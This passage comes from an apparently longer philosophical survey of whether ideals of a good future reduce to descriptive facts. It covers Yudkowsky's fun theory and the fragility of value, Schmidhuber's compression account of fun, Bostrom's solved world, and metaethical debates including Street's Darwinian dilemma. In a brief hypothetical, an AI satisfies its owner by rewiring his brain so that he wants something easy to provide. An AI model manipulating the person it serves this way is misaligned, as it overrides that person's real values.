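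Other researchers try to model how people fall short of perfect planning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, as Lonnie was, and makes weaker assumptions about them than some earlier work did. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers people who learn more from good results than from bad ones. A person with this bias can behave exactly like an unbiased person in an environment with different rewards, so an observer who only watches can't tell whether she is biased.

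A more direct approach is to study people whose wants we already know. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes researchers who estimated a driver's skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is undesirable. Once we know how someone's actions relate to her wants in one task, we can try to infer her wants in another. This works well for driving because drivers clearly want to avoid obstacles. But we don't already know any comparable group's informed wants about whole futures.

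## Fun theory and other attempts to specify a good future

If nobody can yet work out what informed people would want, we could try to say directly what a good future would contain. Yudkowsky tried this two years before he proposed coherent extrapolated volition, and he returned to it in 2008. He called the subject fun theory. Its questions are how much fun the universe has room for, whether people who lived for a million years would run out of it, and what kind of mind could go on having it. He came to use "fun" for much of what other writers call eudaimonia.

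### An endless supply of new problems

Many people suspect that a very long life would be boring. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Singularity Fun Theory*, tries to describe at least one activity that would never become boring. He begins with Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen anything like it has to solve some deep problems, and this is fun. Once she can solve any cube, solving another is relaxing at best. To have more fun with it, she has to invent a new game, such as taking a cube scrambled by only a few turns and reversing exactly those turns. Yudkowsky infers that endless fun requires endless novelty.

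More intelligent minds use up novelty faster because they see sooner that two problems are alike. A person who can solve an ordinary Rubik's Cube might find a four-dimensional version new, while a much more intelligent being might recognise it as the same problem. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks that a mind gains more problems than it loses as its intelligence grows. Humans soon tire of puzzles that could occupy an ape for years, yet they have far more interesting puzzles of their own. He suggests that the range of fun problems grows exponentially with intelligence.

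If we write problems down as strings of binary digits, each extra digit doubles the number of possible problems. But Yudkowsky admits that he has no mathematical proof that the number of problems a mind can understand grows in the same way, or that the amount of fun does. Most long strings are gibberish, and many of the rest describe problems that nobody would enjoy, such as adding up a million random numbers.

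Yudkowsky doubts that abstract problems alone could keep anyone going for a million years, so he adds emotional involvement. We enjoy the smell, taste and chewing of a meal, rather than getting a single burst of pleasure in proportion to its calories. He proposes that people's emotions should likewise reward them for solving the parts of a problem as well as the whole, with excitement rising as they get close to each solution. He first claims only that this kind of fun is sufficient to avoid boredom, but later in the same essay he calls emotional involvement in an ever-expanding range of new problems "necessary and sufficient" for fun that never runs out. The weaker claim is easier to believe, because old friends can enjoy telling the same stories for fifty years, and it isn't obvious that they would have to stop.

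### What makes fun acceptable

People who could redesign their minds could avoid boredom more easily by removing their capacity to feel it, and then enjoy the same potato chip forever. Yudkowsky excludes this by requiring fun to be "philosophically acceptable". He doesn't define the phrase, but he applies it to several cases.

| Change to a person's mind | Yudkowsky's verdict |
|---|---|
| The mechanical steps of her own thinking no longer bore her | Acceptable |
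| An emotion no longer feels fake to her just because she could switch it off | Acceptable |
| She switches on her pleasure centre directly, without any experience to enjoy | The least enlightened course of all |
| She gets the pleasures of sex from solving a Rubik's Cube | A problem, because the cube is probably simpler than sex and involves only one person |
| She is desperate to save someone she knows is a simulated puppet | Possibly self-delusion |

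These verdicts are sensible, but they don't follow from a description of the changes. Someone who stops finding her own mental machinery boring and someone who stimulates her pleasure centre have both prevented boredom by altering themselves, yet Yudkowsky accepts the first change and rejects the second. He might find a descriptive rule that matches all his verdicts, such as that a change must leave a person's interest in real novelty intact, but we would still want to know why that rule is the right one. His definition of fun is descriptive except for the words "philosophically acceptable", and the hardest cases depend on what those words mean.

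Yudkowsky also grants that a drive to solve cubes instead of eating would still be arbitrary, but he adds that our fondness for fat is arbitrary too, since we have it only because fat was valuable to our ancestors. He concedes that if there is an objective morality, fun would probably have little to do with it, and his essay would be irrelevant. The essay gives some reason to think that a very long future need not be dull, but it leaves open whether such a future would be good.

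### The laws of fun

In December 2008 and January 2009, Yudkowsky replaced the essay with a series of blog posts. He summarised them in *31 Laws of Fun* as advice to authors who want to imagine a world where people might actually want to live. New problems are still on the list, but they are now only one of many things that a good life needs:

- Challenge: people should get rid of drudgery to make room for better work, not to be idle.
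- Novelty: people should keep meeting new things, and should become more intelligent only as fast as they can absorb the change.
- Living by one's own strength: people should do interesting things with their own minds and bodies, or with tools they understand, as hunter-gatherers did when they wove their own baskets.
- Continuity: a life should have lasting consequences, which a series of unconnected video games would not.
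- Control: people should plan their own futures, and vastly superior beings should stay out of their way.
- Social ties: people should need one another, so it would be a mistake to give everyone an artificial perfect partner. They should also have a chance to matter in a small group, as people did in bands of about fifty.

Yudkowsky argues that a good future needs challenge because a future without work leads to an absurd end. If machines did everything and people passed the time with computer games, they would want programs to play the difficult parts for them, and would end up staring at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". He concludes that the value of a future depends on its whole history, not only on the state it reaches. But he makes an exception for urgent problems. If a researcher had worked on a cure for cancer for twenty years and an alien offered her one for thirty dollars, she should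 buy it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs her fun.

This exception is surely right, so we have to weigh the listed goods against one another. The laws are little help with this. For example, Yudkowsky thinks that people should be free to run their own lives, but also that extra options can harm them, and that a world full of dangerous temptations would be miserable even for those who resisted. He suggests putting the most dangerous options behind locks that are correspondingly hard to open, but how hard is a matter of judgement. He leaves it to the reader to satisfy all the laws at once, and says that the list is incomplete, partly because he didn't get round to humour.

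The book version of Yudkowsky's posts is equally modest. *Value Theory*, the part that includes some of the posts on fun, describes its subject as the obstacles to a new theory of value and some "intuitively desirable features" of such a theory. The laws of fun contain evaluative terms such as "low-quality drudgery", so a person who had no idea which kinds of work were worth doing could not use the laws to find out.

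According to *Fun Theory*, a wiki article on the subject, our present values are the only basis we have for a value system, so the theory has to promote them rather than invent new ones. It still allows people to drop values that, on reflection, they wish they didn't have, such as bloodlust. The theory's laws therefore rest on what people would want after reflection, as Railton's account of a person's good does, and are a guess at what those wants would be.

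### Whether value is complex

Yudkowsky concludes from the length of his list that no short rule captures everything people value. One argument for this is that every simple rule has counterexamples. Maximising pleasure might mean putting everyone in Nozick's experience machine, maximising novelty might mean showing people endless random images, and maximising challenge might make their lives exhausting. In *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that no one value determines whether a complicated event is good, "and no five values, either".

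He also appeals to evolution. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more descendants, but it didn't make people want descendants above all else. It gave them hunger, curiosity, love, a dislike of repetition and many other drives, and people pursue what these drives make them want for its own sake. We have no reason to expect a set of drives that arose this way to follow a simple rule.

The argument from evolution is good evidence that human desires are complicated, but weaker evidence that goodness is complicated. A hedonist can say that evolution gave us many desires but that only pleasure makes satisfying them worthwhile, and that our intuitions about the counterexamples come from the same haphazard process as the desires. Goodness could also be complicated and still reduce to descriptive facts. Health, for example, depends on thousands of facts about the body, all of them descriptive.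 If Yudkowsky is right, the difficulty is that a descriptive statement of our ideal would be extremely long, and nobody could be sure it was complete.

### Whether value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that a future can lose almost all its worth by lacking just one of the things we value. He gives three examples:

- A mind has nearly all human values but doesn't mind repetition. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
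- A mind has the feelings that people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has helped a friend or made a discovery, and has done neither.
- A machine makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being need not dislike repetition. A creature that never tries anything new will miss opportunities, but that gives it a reason to explore only while exploring is worthwhile. Suppose an agent has 1,000 days and ten activities to choose from, each with a fixed reward. It should try each activity once and then spend the other 990 days on the best one. If the rewards could change, it should check the alternatives now and then. A person would be bored long before the thousandth day, because people want novelty for its own sake and not just as a way to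 find something better to repeat. Yudkowsky thinks evolution could easily have produced minds without this desire.

The argument shows that a mind could lack something we value and never come to miss it. Two more steps take us from there to fragility. If a powerful system gives no weight to novelty, and novelty uses up resources that it could spend on something else, the system will eliminate novelty altogether. That step is plausible. The other concerns how the things we value combine. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 10 for novelty (n), for pleasant experience (e) and for contact with reality (r), and compare two ways to calculate its value:

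V₁ = n + e + r

V₂ = n × e × r

| | Sum (V₁) | Product (V₂) |
|---|---|---|
| All three score 10 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Novelty falls to 0 | 20 | 0 |

If value is the sum of three ingredients, one of which is novelty, a future without novelty loses a third of its value, whereas it loses everything if value is their product. We can't determine which formula is correct from the claim that value is complex, since both have the same ingredients.

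Yudkowsky's examples are meant to convince us that value is more like the product. Most people will agree about the machine without experiences, although Moore once thought that a beautiful world would be good even if nobody saw it. The mind that repeats one perfect experience is more controversial. Its future would rank among the best possible on Bentham's sum if the experience were pleasant enough. So the claim that value is fragile rests on an evaluative judgement about how goods combine, as Moore's doctrine of organic unities did.

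Yudkowsky also gives a reason to doubt that value is as fragile as he says. He claims that a future will be almost worthless unless it inherits human values reliably and in detail. But in *In Praise of Boredom*, also from January 2009, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, though he calls making any such list a fool's errand. He says that if an alien species had evolved just these few, "we might even want to be friends". If we would welcome aliens who shared only these three qualities with us, a future could differ from our ideal in many details and still be well worth having. Similarly, a future shaped by one decent person's values would probably seem flawed to the rest of us, but few of us would call it worthless.

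### What "right" refers to

In 2002 Yudkowsky allowed that an objective morality might exist and might make fun irrelevant. By 2008 he had given up hope of one that could persuade every possible mind. He now held that "right" names a fixed computation, a procedure that takes a description of a situation and returns a verdict. Our values determine which computation the word names, but its verdicts don't depend on what anyone wants or believes.

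He compares this to a calculator working out 2 + 3. Its display depends on its transistors, but the question is not about transistors. If the calculator broke and displayed 6, the answer would still be 5. Likewise, a person's brain produces her judgement that she should pull a child off the train tracks, but the judgement is about the child, not her brain.

Yudkowsky tests whether a judgement is about the speaker's own mind by imagining that the speaker's preferences change. Suppose I choose ice cream with walnuts because I like walnuts more than almonds. If I came to like almonds more, it would be right for me to choose almonds instead, so this judgement depends on my preference. But if I stopped caring about children, it would not become right to leave the child on the tracks.

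This distinguishes Yudkowsky's view from the simpler one that "I should do X" is true when I would try to do X if I were fully informed. *Morality as Fixed Computation* opens with the philosopher Toby Ord asking whether Yudkowsky meant the simpler view. Yudkowsky replied that he had not made himself clear, and asked readers to imagine an AI designed to do what its owner wants. The AI could do this by altering the owner's brain so that he wanted something easy to provide. If "right" meant whatever he wanted at the time, the altered man would be getting what was right. On Yudkowsky's view, "right" still refers to the computation that the man's original values picked out. By the same reasoning, if a drug made everyone enjoy cruelty, cruelty would be as wrong as before.

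Because arguments can change our values, Yudkowsky includes in the computation all the arguments that could do so and how we would respond to them, rather than relying only on our present opinions. This makes the view more attractive but harder to state. A persuasive argument and a drug can both change what a person values, but only the argument is supposed to count. To distinguish them in descriptive terms, he would need to say what makes an argument good without using the word "good". Harsanyi and Railton faced the same difficulty when they tried to describe good reasoning.

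He also tries to explain why goodness seems to be something beyond the things that are good. The brain considers the life, truth, happiness and freedom at stake in a situation and labels the result "good". We then experience the label as if it were a further property. He says that when we add all these values up, "there is nothing else left", but that we may think they can't account for the label together because none of them does alone. If he is right about the psychology, Moore's questions would feel open even if value did reduce to these things. That removes some of the support for Moore's view, but it doesn't prove that value reduces to them, since a non-naturalist can accept the same account of the brain.

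### The pebble-sorters and the charge of relativism

Yudkowsky illustrates his view with a parable, *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, about creatures who care only about making heaps of pebbles of the correct size. They can tell at a glance that a heap of 7 is correct and a heap of 8 is not, but they disagree about large heaps. A leader once proclaimed that 91 was correct, and his followers built many heaps of 91. Later generations realized this was a mistake and scattered them.

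The pebble-sorters don't know it, but a heap is correct when its number of pebbles is prime, so a heap of 91 is incorrect because 91 is 7 × 13. Their ideal can therefore be stated exactly in descriptive terms. They can be wrong about which heaps are correct, and they have made progress. A sufficiently intelligent machine could work out the rule and tell them that 1,957 is incorrect too, because it is 19 × 103. But working out the rule would not make the machine want to build prime heaps, and we understand the rule without wanting to build them either. Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent machine could understand human values just as well and be just as indifferent to them.

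Several readers of *Inseparably Right* objected that this is relativism under another name. One complained that Yudkowsky had defined about six billion kinds of rightness, one for each person alive. Another asked how Bob and Sally can disagree about whether abortion is wrong if each of them uses "wrong" for a different computation. This is the Moral Twin Earth problem applied to two people instead of two planets. A commenter on *The Meaning of Right*, another post in the series, similarly said that in ordinary use we assume everybody means the same thing by "right".

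Yudkowsky answered that his account of morality is "real and objective, just not universal". He uses "good" to refer to facts like whether the child is off the tracks, which don't depend on anyone's beliefs or feelings. This fairly answers the charge that he makes right and wrong a matter of opinion. When he calls slavery wrong, he means it is wrong even in a society where everyone approves of it.

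Yudkowsky's view doesn't explain how Bob and Sally disagree. One reader suggested on his behalf that the part of the mind that responds to moral arguments should be nearly the same in all of us, because it is a complex product of evolution. Bob and Sally would then be referring to the same computation, and at least one of them would be wrong about its output. This explanation works only to the extent that people are alike in this respect. Yudkowsky's view also implies that humans and pebble-sorters don't disagree at all, because "right" and "correct" are answers to different questions.

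Another reader pointed out that someone could make the same speech to a machine that wanted only paperclips, telling it that "good" means "produces the most paperclips" and that it needs no further justification. Yudkowsky has no argument that would persuade such a machine, and he doesn't think there could be one. He holds that justification has to start from some values, and that it is incoherent to ask for an argument that would convince a mind with none. He may well be right. It follows that his ideal has authority only over those who already share the values it comes from, or would share them after hearing the arguments.

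### Fun as progress in compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a theory with a much more exact definition of fun. He developed it from 1990 onwards to explain curiosity and creativity, and to build machines that have them. On his theory, a learner has fun when it finds a shorter way to describe what it has observed. If h is everything it has recorded so far, and C is the number of bits it needs to store h, its reward for a step of learning is:

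reward = C(h) before learning − C(h) after learning

Suppose a learner has a record of 800 bits and then notices that the last 200 are a copy of the first 200. It can replace the last 200 with an instruction to repeat the first 200. If the instruction takes 50 bits, the record now takes 650, and the learner's reward is 800 − 650 = 150.

Pure noise gives no reward because it has no pattern to find. There are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible records of 800 bits but fewer than 2⁶⁵¹ descriptions of 650 bits or less, so the chance that a random record has a description that short is less than one in 2¹⁴⁹. A blank screen also gives no reward once the learner has noticed that it is blank, because the learner's description of it is already as short as it can be. This explains rather well why people lose interest in things that are completely predictable and in things that make no sense to them.

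The theory also implies that any fixed set of data can provide only a limited amount of fun. If the learner later compresses its record from 650 bits to 600, it gets another 50 bits of reward, for a total of 800 − 600 = 200. Its total can never exceed the original 800, however it divides up the learning. Endless fun therefore requires new data with new patterns, which is close to what Yudkowsky proposed in 2002.

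Schmidhuber's quantity is a descriptive fact, but it probably doesn't measure what is worth having. A bit saved by understanding a friend's character counts the same as a bit saved by spotting a pattern in car number plates. A torturer who learned to predict his victims' cries would get a reward for it. But a person who rereads a favourite poem without noticing anything new gets no reward, and neither does someone who sits quietly with her mother. Schmidhuber could reasonably say that these experiences are good but aren't fun in his sense, though his theory would then describe only one good thing among many. We would also still need a reason to think that compression is good when a person finds it dull, or that it is what makes fun good when she enjoys it.

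### A function for fun

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, build on Schmidhuber's distinction between compressing old data better and seeking out new data to compress. They represent both minds and pieces of information as strings of digits, and define a function, fun(x, y), which is either true or false. It is true for mind x and information y if:

1. x is able to turn y efficiently into knowledge, and
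2. either x has never done this with y before, or x considers the process fun.

They call the two possibilities in the second condition novelty fun and process fun. A biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Euler had process fun when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a fact Euclid had proved about 2,000 years earlier. Washing the dishes usually involves neither kind of fun.

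The definition has two faults. It defines fun as a process but uses the word "fun" to specify that process, so it doesn't explain what fun consists in. It also makes every new piece of information fun for anyone who can understand it, including tomorrow's share price of a company they have never heard of. Ziesche and Yampolskiy say that people find many novelties boring, so the formal definition doesn't match their own view.

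Ziesche and Yampolskiy ask whether there is an infinite amount of fun. We can picture a table with a row for every mind, a column for every piece of information, and "true" or "false" in each cell. Fun is infinite if "true" appears infinitely often in the table, and a particular person has access to infinite fun if it appears infinitely often in her row. Ziesche and Yampolskiy say they can't prove either claim, and they think it almost certain that some people's access is limited. They expect future people to have access to much more fun than we do, because technology has given people more free time and more to discover.

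Even a complete table would not rank futures. It has no degrees of fun, so it treats a mildly amusing television programme and the discovery of a lifetime alike. It would also include minds for which everything is fun. Ziesche and Yampolskiy mention that technology might alter a person so that she enjoyed washing dishes without interruption. Her row would then contain "true" for dishwashing, but we could not learn from it whether her life was good.

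### What is left to do when every problem is solved

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a similar future in *Deep Utopia* (2024), in which technology has solved every practical problem. He points out that people would lose their jobs and also part of their reason for many leisure activities. If a pill could make people fit, they would not need to exercise for their health, and if a machine could put knowledge straight into their brains, they would not need to study. He asks what could still make such lives worth living.

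Bostrom answers that people could still have pleasure, and could have it in rich and fitting experiences, such as appreciating beauty. They could do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get the ball into the hole using only clubs. And they could have purposes that come from their ties to other people and to traditions. If your friend wants you to sing at her wedding, no machine can do it for you, because she wants you to be the one who sings.

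Artificial purposes may not be enough. *31 Laws of Fun* warns that offering people a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even if they refuse the offer. A climber who could appear on the summit by pressing a button might find it hard to take the climb seriously. Yudkowsky proposes limiting people's options. Bostrom's point about social ties suggests another answer, because a promise to climb with a friend gives the climber a reason to ignore the button.

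Yudkowsky had already tried something similar in 2002. He worried that in a safe world nobody could do anything important for the people they loved, and suggested that a person might help a partner conquer a kingdom in a multiplayer game. For this to matter, the partner would have to want the kingdom enough to be unhappy without it. He wasn't sure that people should preserve unhappiness for the sake of this kind of love. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both imagine such cases and judge what would be missing from them, which is also how Moore identified affection and the enjoyment of beauty as goods.

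### How the programmes do on the five tests

| | Yudkowsky's later view | Schmidhuber | Ziesche and Yampolskiy | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Whatever our values pick out, after all the arguments | What a curious learner seeks | What a mind finds fun, which is circular | What would still be worth doing in a solved world, which is evaluative |
| Filler | An unfinished list of goods | Progress in compression | New knowledge or an enjoyable process | Several kinds of good |
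| Uniqueness | No rule for trading one good against another | Yes, for a given learner and method of compression | Only true or false, with no degrees | No rule for trading one good against another |
| Measurement | Judgements about imagined cases | Exact for a machine whose code we can inspect | None | Judgements about imagined cases |
| Authority | Only over those who share the values | None claimed | None claimed | Depends on the reader's agreement |

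Schmidhuber's theory does best on the tests that temperature passes, but it is the least plausible as an ideal of a whole future. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's lists are much more plausible, but they are less exact and rely on judgement at every step. This is probably because Yudkowsky and Bostrom can add a good whenever they think of a life that seems to lack something, while Schmidhuber has to accept whatever his formula implies.

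A list of what we value is also different from an account of why those things are valuable. Someone could write out Yudkowsky's laws in purely descriptive terms, with figures for how often people should meet new problems and how many friends they should have. Sidgwick could say the items on this list are good only because they are pleasant. Moore could say they have a further property, goodness, which the list doesn't mention. A follower of Foot could say they are what human beings need to live well. All three could agree about every item and use the list to plan the same future.

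Yudkowsky tries to explain why the items on the list are good with his theory of "right". He holds that they are what humans refer to when they use the word "good", and that there is nothing further to explain. If so, the list would reduce goodness to descriptive facts as well as naming good things. But the same account could be given of the pebble-sorters, his imagined creatures who value heaps with a prime number of pebbles, and most people believe there is more reason to value friendship than a heap of 7 pebbles. Yudkowsky can agree that friendship is better, since he uses "better" to refer to human values, but he can't offer a reason that a pebble-sorter would have to accept.

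## The view that ideals rest on attitudes

Some philosophers conclude from cases like that of the pebble-sorters that nothing is good independently of anyone's attitudes. Suppose Maria says that a future full of friendship is good. These philosophers have at least four different accounts of what she is doing:

- Subjectivism: she is reporting an attitude. Her sentence means something like "I approve of a future full of friendship".
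- Expressivism: she is expressing an attitude without reporting it. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard hold views of this kind.
- Constructivism: she is saying something that is true if it follows from her own values. Sharon Street defends this view.
- Error theory: she is saying that such a future is good whatever anyone's attitudes are, and this is false because nothing is good in that way. J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce are its best-known defenders.

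Copp notes that error theory and noncognitivism, the family of views that includes expressivism, are compatible with the claim that all facts are natural. Someone who accepts any of the four accounts need not posit Moore's non-natural property. But the accounts have different implications for whether an ideal reduces to descriptive facts.

### Reporting and expressing

If subjectivism is true, ideals reduce easily to descriptive facts. When Maria says that a future is good, she means that she approves of it, and whether she approves is a psychological fact. But if Ben replies that the same future is not good, he means only that he doesn't approve of it. Both can be right, so they aren't disagreeing, although they seem to be. Moore raised this objection in *Ethics*.

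Expressivists can explain the disagreement. A person who says "Let's go home" usually wants to go home, but the sentence doesn't report that desire, and it would be odd to answer "That's false". Someone who disagrees says "No, let's stay", and the two disagree because they can't do both. Gibbard similarly thinks that to judge a future worth bringing about is, roughly, to plan to bring it about if one can. Maria and Ben disagree because nobody could carry out both of their plans.

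An expressivist can therefore accept a complete description of Maria's mind, including every attitude she has. Ben could believe all of it and still plan for a different future. To agree with Maria, he has to share her attitude, not just believe that she has it. This would explain why Moore's questions seem open, because no description of a future, or of what people feel about it, amounts to a decision to pursue it. Expressivists can state in descriptive terms what people are doing when they call a future good. But they deny that this tells us which futures are good, so on their view the ideal itself does not reduce to descriptive facts.

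Peter Geach found a difficulty for this view in arguments like the following:

1. If slavery is bad, a hereditary class of servants is bad.
2. Slavery is bad.
3. So a hereditary class of servants is bad.

Someone can accept the first line without disapproving of slavery, so "slavery is bad" doesn't express disapproval there. But the argument is valid only if the words mean the same in both lines. Gibbard answers that each judgement rules out certain combinations of plans. The first line rules out opposing slavery while accepting the servants, and the second rules out accepting slavery, so anyone who accepts both judgements has to oppose the servants. Critics reply that he still has to explain why some plans are inconsistent with others, since wanting two incompatible things is common and not obviously a logical mistake.

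### Following from one's values, or from nothing

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives an example of a constructivist view. A person has a reason to do something if she would judge that she has one in reflective equilibrium, after revising her beliefs until they fit together. What she would judge is a descriptive fact if we can say which revisions count without using evaluative words. Consistency might be a descriptive enough standard, but the order of her revisions may affect the result, as it may for Railton's informed adviser.

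Street counts Railton's account of a person's good as on her side of the debate. On that account, if Ann changed so that her fully informed self no longer wanted a long life for her, a long life would no longer be part of her good. Street also counts views on which our present attitudes permanently fix what "good" refers to as on her side, and Yudkowsky's theory of "right" seems to be one of these.

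Mackie thought ordinary moral claims are about values that are part of the world and would guide anyone who knew of them. He argued that such values would be utterly unlike anything else we know, and that none exist. On this view, no fact could make an ideal true, so ideals don't reduce to facts, though we can still describe what Maria wants.

Joyce makes an argument similar to Harman's challenge, but based on evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* compares it to the case against witches, since we can explain why people believed in witches without assuming that any existed. The argument supports doubt about moral claims more than the conclusion that they are false. A realist can also reply, as Sturgeon did to Harman, that moral facts help explain our moral beliefs.

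### The Darwinian dilemma

Street's own argument is against realism, which she defines as the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes. It goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. A realist must say either that this influence was unrelated to the independent truths about value or that it was related to them.
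3. If it was unrelated, our judgements about value are probably mostly wrong, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it was related, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths.
5. But there is a better scientific explanation of our values, which doesn't mention truths about value at all.
6. So a realist has to accept either that we are probably wrong about most of what we value or a poor scientific theory.

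The evidence for the first premise is that people almost everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, look after their children and return favours. They could have thought that someone's kindness was a reason to harm her, but creatures who thought so would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have fed or groomed them. Street thinks selection acted on basic inclinations like these, which then influenced what people judged on reflection. She accepts that this account is partly speculative.

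Street illustrates the third premise with a boat that sets out for Bermuda and goes wherever the wind and tides take it. As a rough picture, suppose there are 20 basic yes-or-no questions about value, and that natural selection settled our answers independently of the truth, like a series of coin tosses. The chance of getting at least 15 right would be about 2%. But real values are not independent of one another as coin tosses are, and the odds depend on which other values we think we could have had. Hopster (2019) makes a similar point about a later version of Street's argument and concludes that the argument works against only some kinds of realism.

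The better explanation in the fifth premise is that judgements about value connect a situation with a useful response, like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove. People who thought they should care for their children did so, and more of those children survived, whether or not the thought was true. This also explains values that many of us now reject. People strongly tend to think that outsiders matter less, and it is hard to believe that this tendency spread because outsiders do matter less.

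Constructivists avoid the dilemma because they think, in Street's words, that "valuing was (and still is) prior to value". Selection gave us our first values, they argue, and truths about value depend on how those values fit together. On this view, it is no coincidence that breaking a leg is bad and that we evolved to think so.

Realists can object that people also reason about their values. Street replies that reasoning only tests some of our values against others, so if selection distorted them all, it also distorted the ones we test with. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this assumes evolution has shaped all of our values. We understand quantum field theory, although understanding it was no use to our ancestors, and perhaps we learned about value with the same general abilities. Street thinks an ability to grasp independent values would, like an eye, be too specialised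 to have evolved by accident. The comparison with physics is only partly reassuring, because physicists can use experiments to correct their instincts. In *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, Isserow argues that we don't yet have the evidence to tell whether morality evolved in a way that undermines moral knowledge.

### Replies from naturalists and non-naturalists

David Copp replies that if value is natural, evolution could easily have helped us to recognise it. On his theory, moral truths depend on which moral codes would best enable a society to meet its basic needs, such as survival, cooperation and peace with its neighbours. Human beings evolved in groups that needed cooperation, so we should expect their moral beliefs to be roughly right about what promotes it. Bloomfield makes a similar point using taste, which evolved to help us tell nourishing food from poison and usually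 does so, although junk food can mislead us. He thinks Street's argument succeeds against non-naturalists but fails against naturalists like himself.

Street answers that although we may have evolved to notice what holds a society together, Copp also needs to know that this is what moral truths are about. He relies on his own judgements to reach that conclusion, and evolution shaped those too. If God had told us the moral truths, we could compare our beliefs with them, but Copp is comparing our evolved beliefs with a theory that evolved minds find appealing. Copp has shown that if his theory is true, we could have come to know many moral truths. But Street seems right that this doesn't give us a reason to prefer his theory to one on which evolution misled us.

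In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) accepts that non-naturalists need to explain how anyone could know about value. He suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed us towards valuing what helps us survive, and so towards valuing some things that really are good, even though their goodness didn't cause our beliefs. A realist would then no longer need 15 separate pieces of luck, because one fact about survival would make many of the answers to the 20 questions right.

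Street can again object that only an evolved mind would find it obvious that survival is good. Selection also favours the spread of genes more than survival, and both cruelty and kindness can help genes spread, so Enoch's suggestion covers only some of our values. But it isn't clear that Street can forbid him to use any evaluative judgement. If we may assume nothing about what is good, we also can't say that evolution probably led us away from it.

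Many realists think pain is their best example, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street uses cases like Hewitt's, in which patients no longer mind a sensation. Suppose the sensation is still pain, and a further drug makes a patient enjoy it. It is then hard to believe that the sensation itself gives him a reason to stop it. If the sensation is no longer pain, then part of what makes a sensation painful is our reaction against it, so the badness of pain depends on an attitude. This is a good argument against the claim that pain is bad independently of all attitudes. A realist could retreat to the claim that sensations people hate are bad whether or not anyone judges them to be.

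### The helium case

Even if an ideal existed independently of all our attitudes, we could ask why it should matter to us. Joe Carlsmith imagines a universe whose true values favour making as much helium as possible. People discover this and understand it completely, but they don't care about helium, and nothing they could learn would make them care. Aliens who do care about it are appalled that humans waste their time on games and love.

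By assumption, everyone in this universe has a reason to make helium, so the ideal has authority in the sense used for the five tests. But it is hard to believe that such a reason could exist. One realist answer is that human beings would be defective. Most of us think that a man who feels nothing when he hurts people still has a reason to stop, and we might be missing the value of helium in the same way. This answer is consistent, but we can tell the man what his victims' pain is like, whereas nobody could tell us anything about helium that made it seem worth having. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, argues that knowing what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do. In the helium case, a person could accept that she ought to make helium and still wonder whether to do it.

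Other realists deny that the case is possible. They hold that anyone who fully understood what was good would come to care about it, so if we could never care about helium, helium isn't the highest good. This view gives the ideal much more authority, but it requires facts that can change a person's motives whatever she cared about before. Carlsmith thinks we lack even a rudimentary picture of how facts could do this.

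A realist can also say that we are much more certain that friendship matters and helium doesn't than we could be of any proof to the contrary. Most of us would probably think so if someone showed us such a proof. But this argument relies on our present values, and Street's dilemma is meant to show that a realist isn't entitled to trust them.

If value depends on attitudes, people who could never care about helium have no reason to make it. The drawback is that the same reasoning applies to a being that wants only to cause as much pain as possible. If its wants are perfectly coherent, a constructivist has to say that the being has reason to cause pain and is making no mistake, though we could still fight it or bargain with it.

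### Whether a whole society can be wrong

Suppose everyone in a society wants a future in which a hereditary class of servants does all the unpleasant work, and the servants have learned to want it too. A realist can say that they are all wrong.

A subjectivist can't say this so easily. If "good" means "what I approve of", each of these people says something true when she calls the future good. If it means "what my society approves of", the first reformer who condemns the arrangement says something false.

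Error theorists think the society is wrong to call its future good, but they think a society that calls equality good is wrong too. They can still criticise people for believing falsehoods about the servants, such as that they feel less pain, or for wanting incompatible things. They can also dislike the arrangement and try to end it. But they can't say that a society that abolishes it has moved closer to the truth about value.

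Expressivists can say that the society is wrong, and that it would be wrong even if everyone in the world agreed with it. Blackburn treats the second claim as another moral judgement, which expresses opposition to such arrangements whatever people think of them. He explains the thought "I might be wrong" as the thought that my attitudes might change if I improved in ways I would now recognise as improvements, such as becoming better informed or more sympathetic. The philosopher Andy Egan objects that this creates a strange difference between me and everyone else, because I could suspect other people of a mistake that would survive all such improvement, but never myself.

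For a constructivist like Street, the answer depends on what else these people value. Someone who thinks that membership in another group is a reason to treat a person worse is mistaken if this judgement would not survive reflective equilibrium. A whole society can be wrong in the same way. Its members may believe that people should be free to choose their work but never have asked why this doesn't apply to the servants. But if their values fit together perfectly, they have made no mistake that they could discover by reflection. Outsiders could still condemn the arrangement by their own standards, but they would have no argument that its defenders had to accept, unless reflection tends to lead people with different values to the same conclusions.

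## Whether flourishing can be measured without a value judgement

Bloomfield treats which lives flourish as a research question, and Boyd expects research to show which goods belong to his cluster. Both therefore need a way to measure how much people flourish. Psychologists have written many questionnaires for this purpose. If one of them measured flourishing as well as a thermometer measures temperature, that would be good evidence that flourishing is a descriptive fact.

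### What the questionnaires ask

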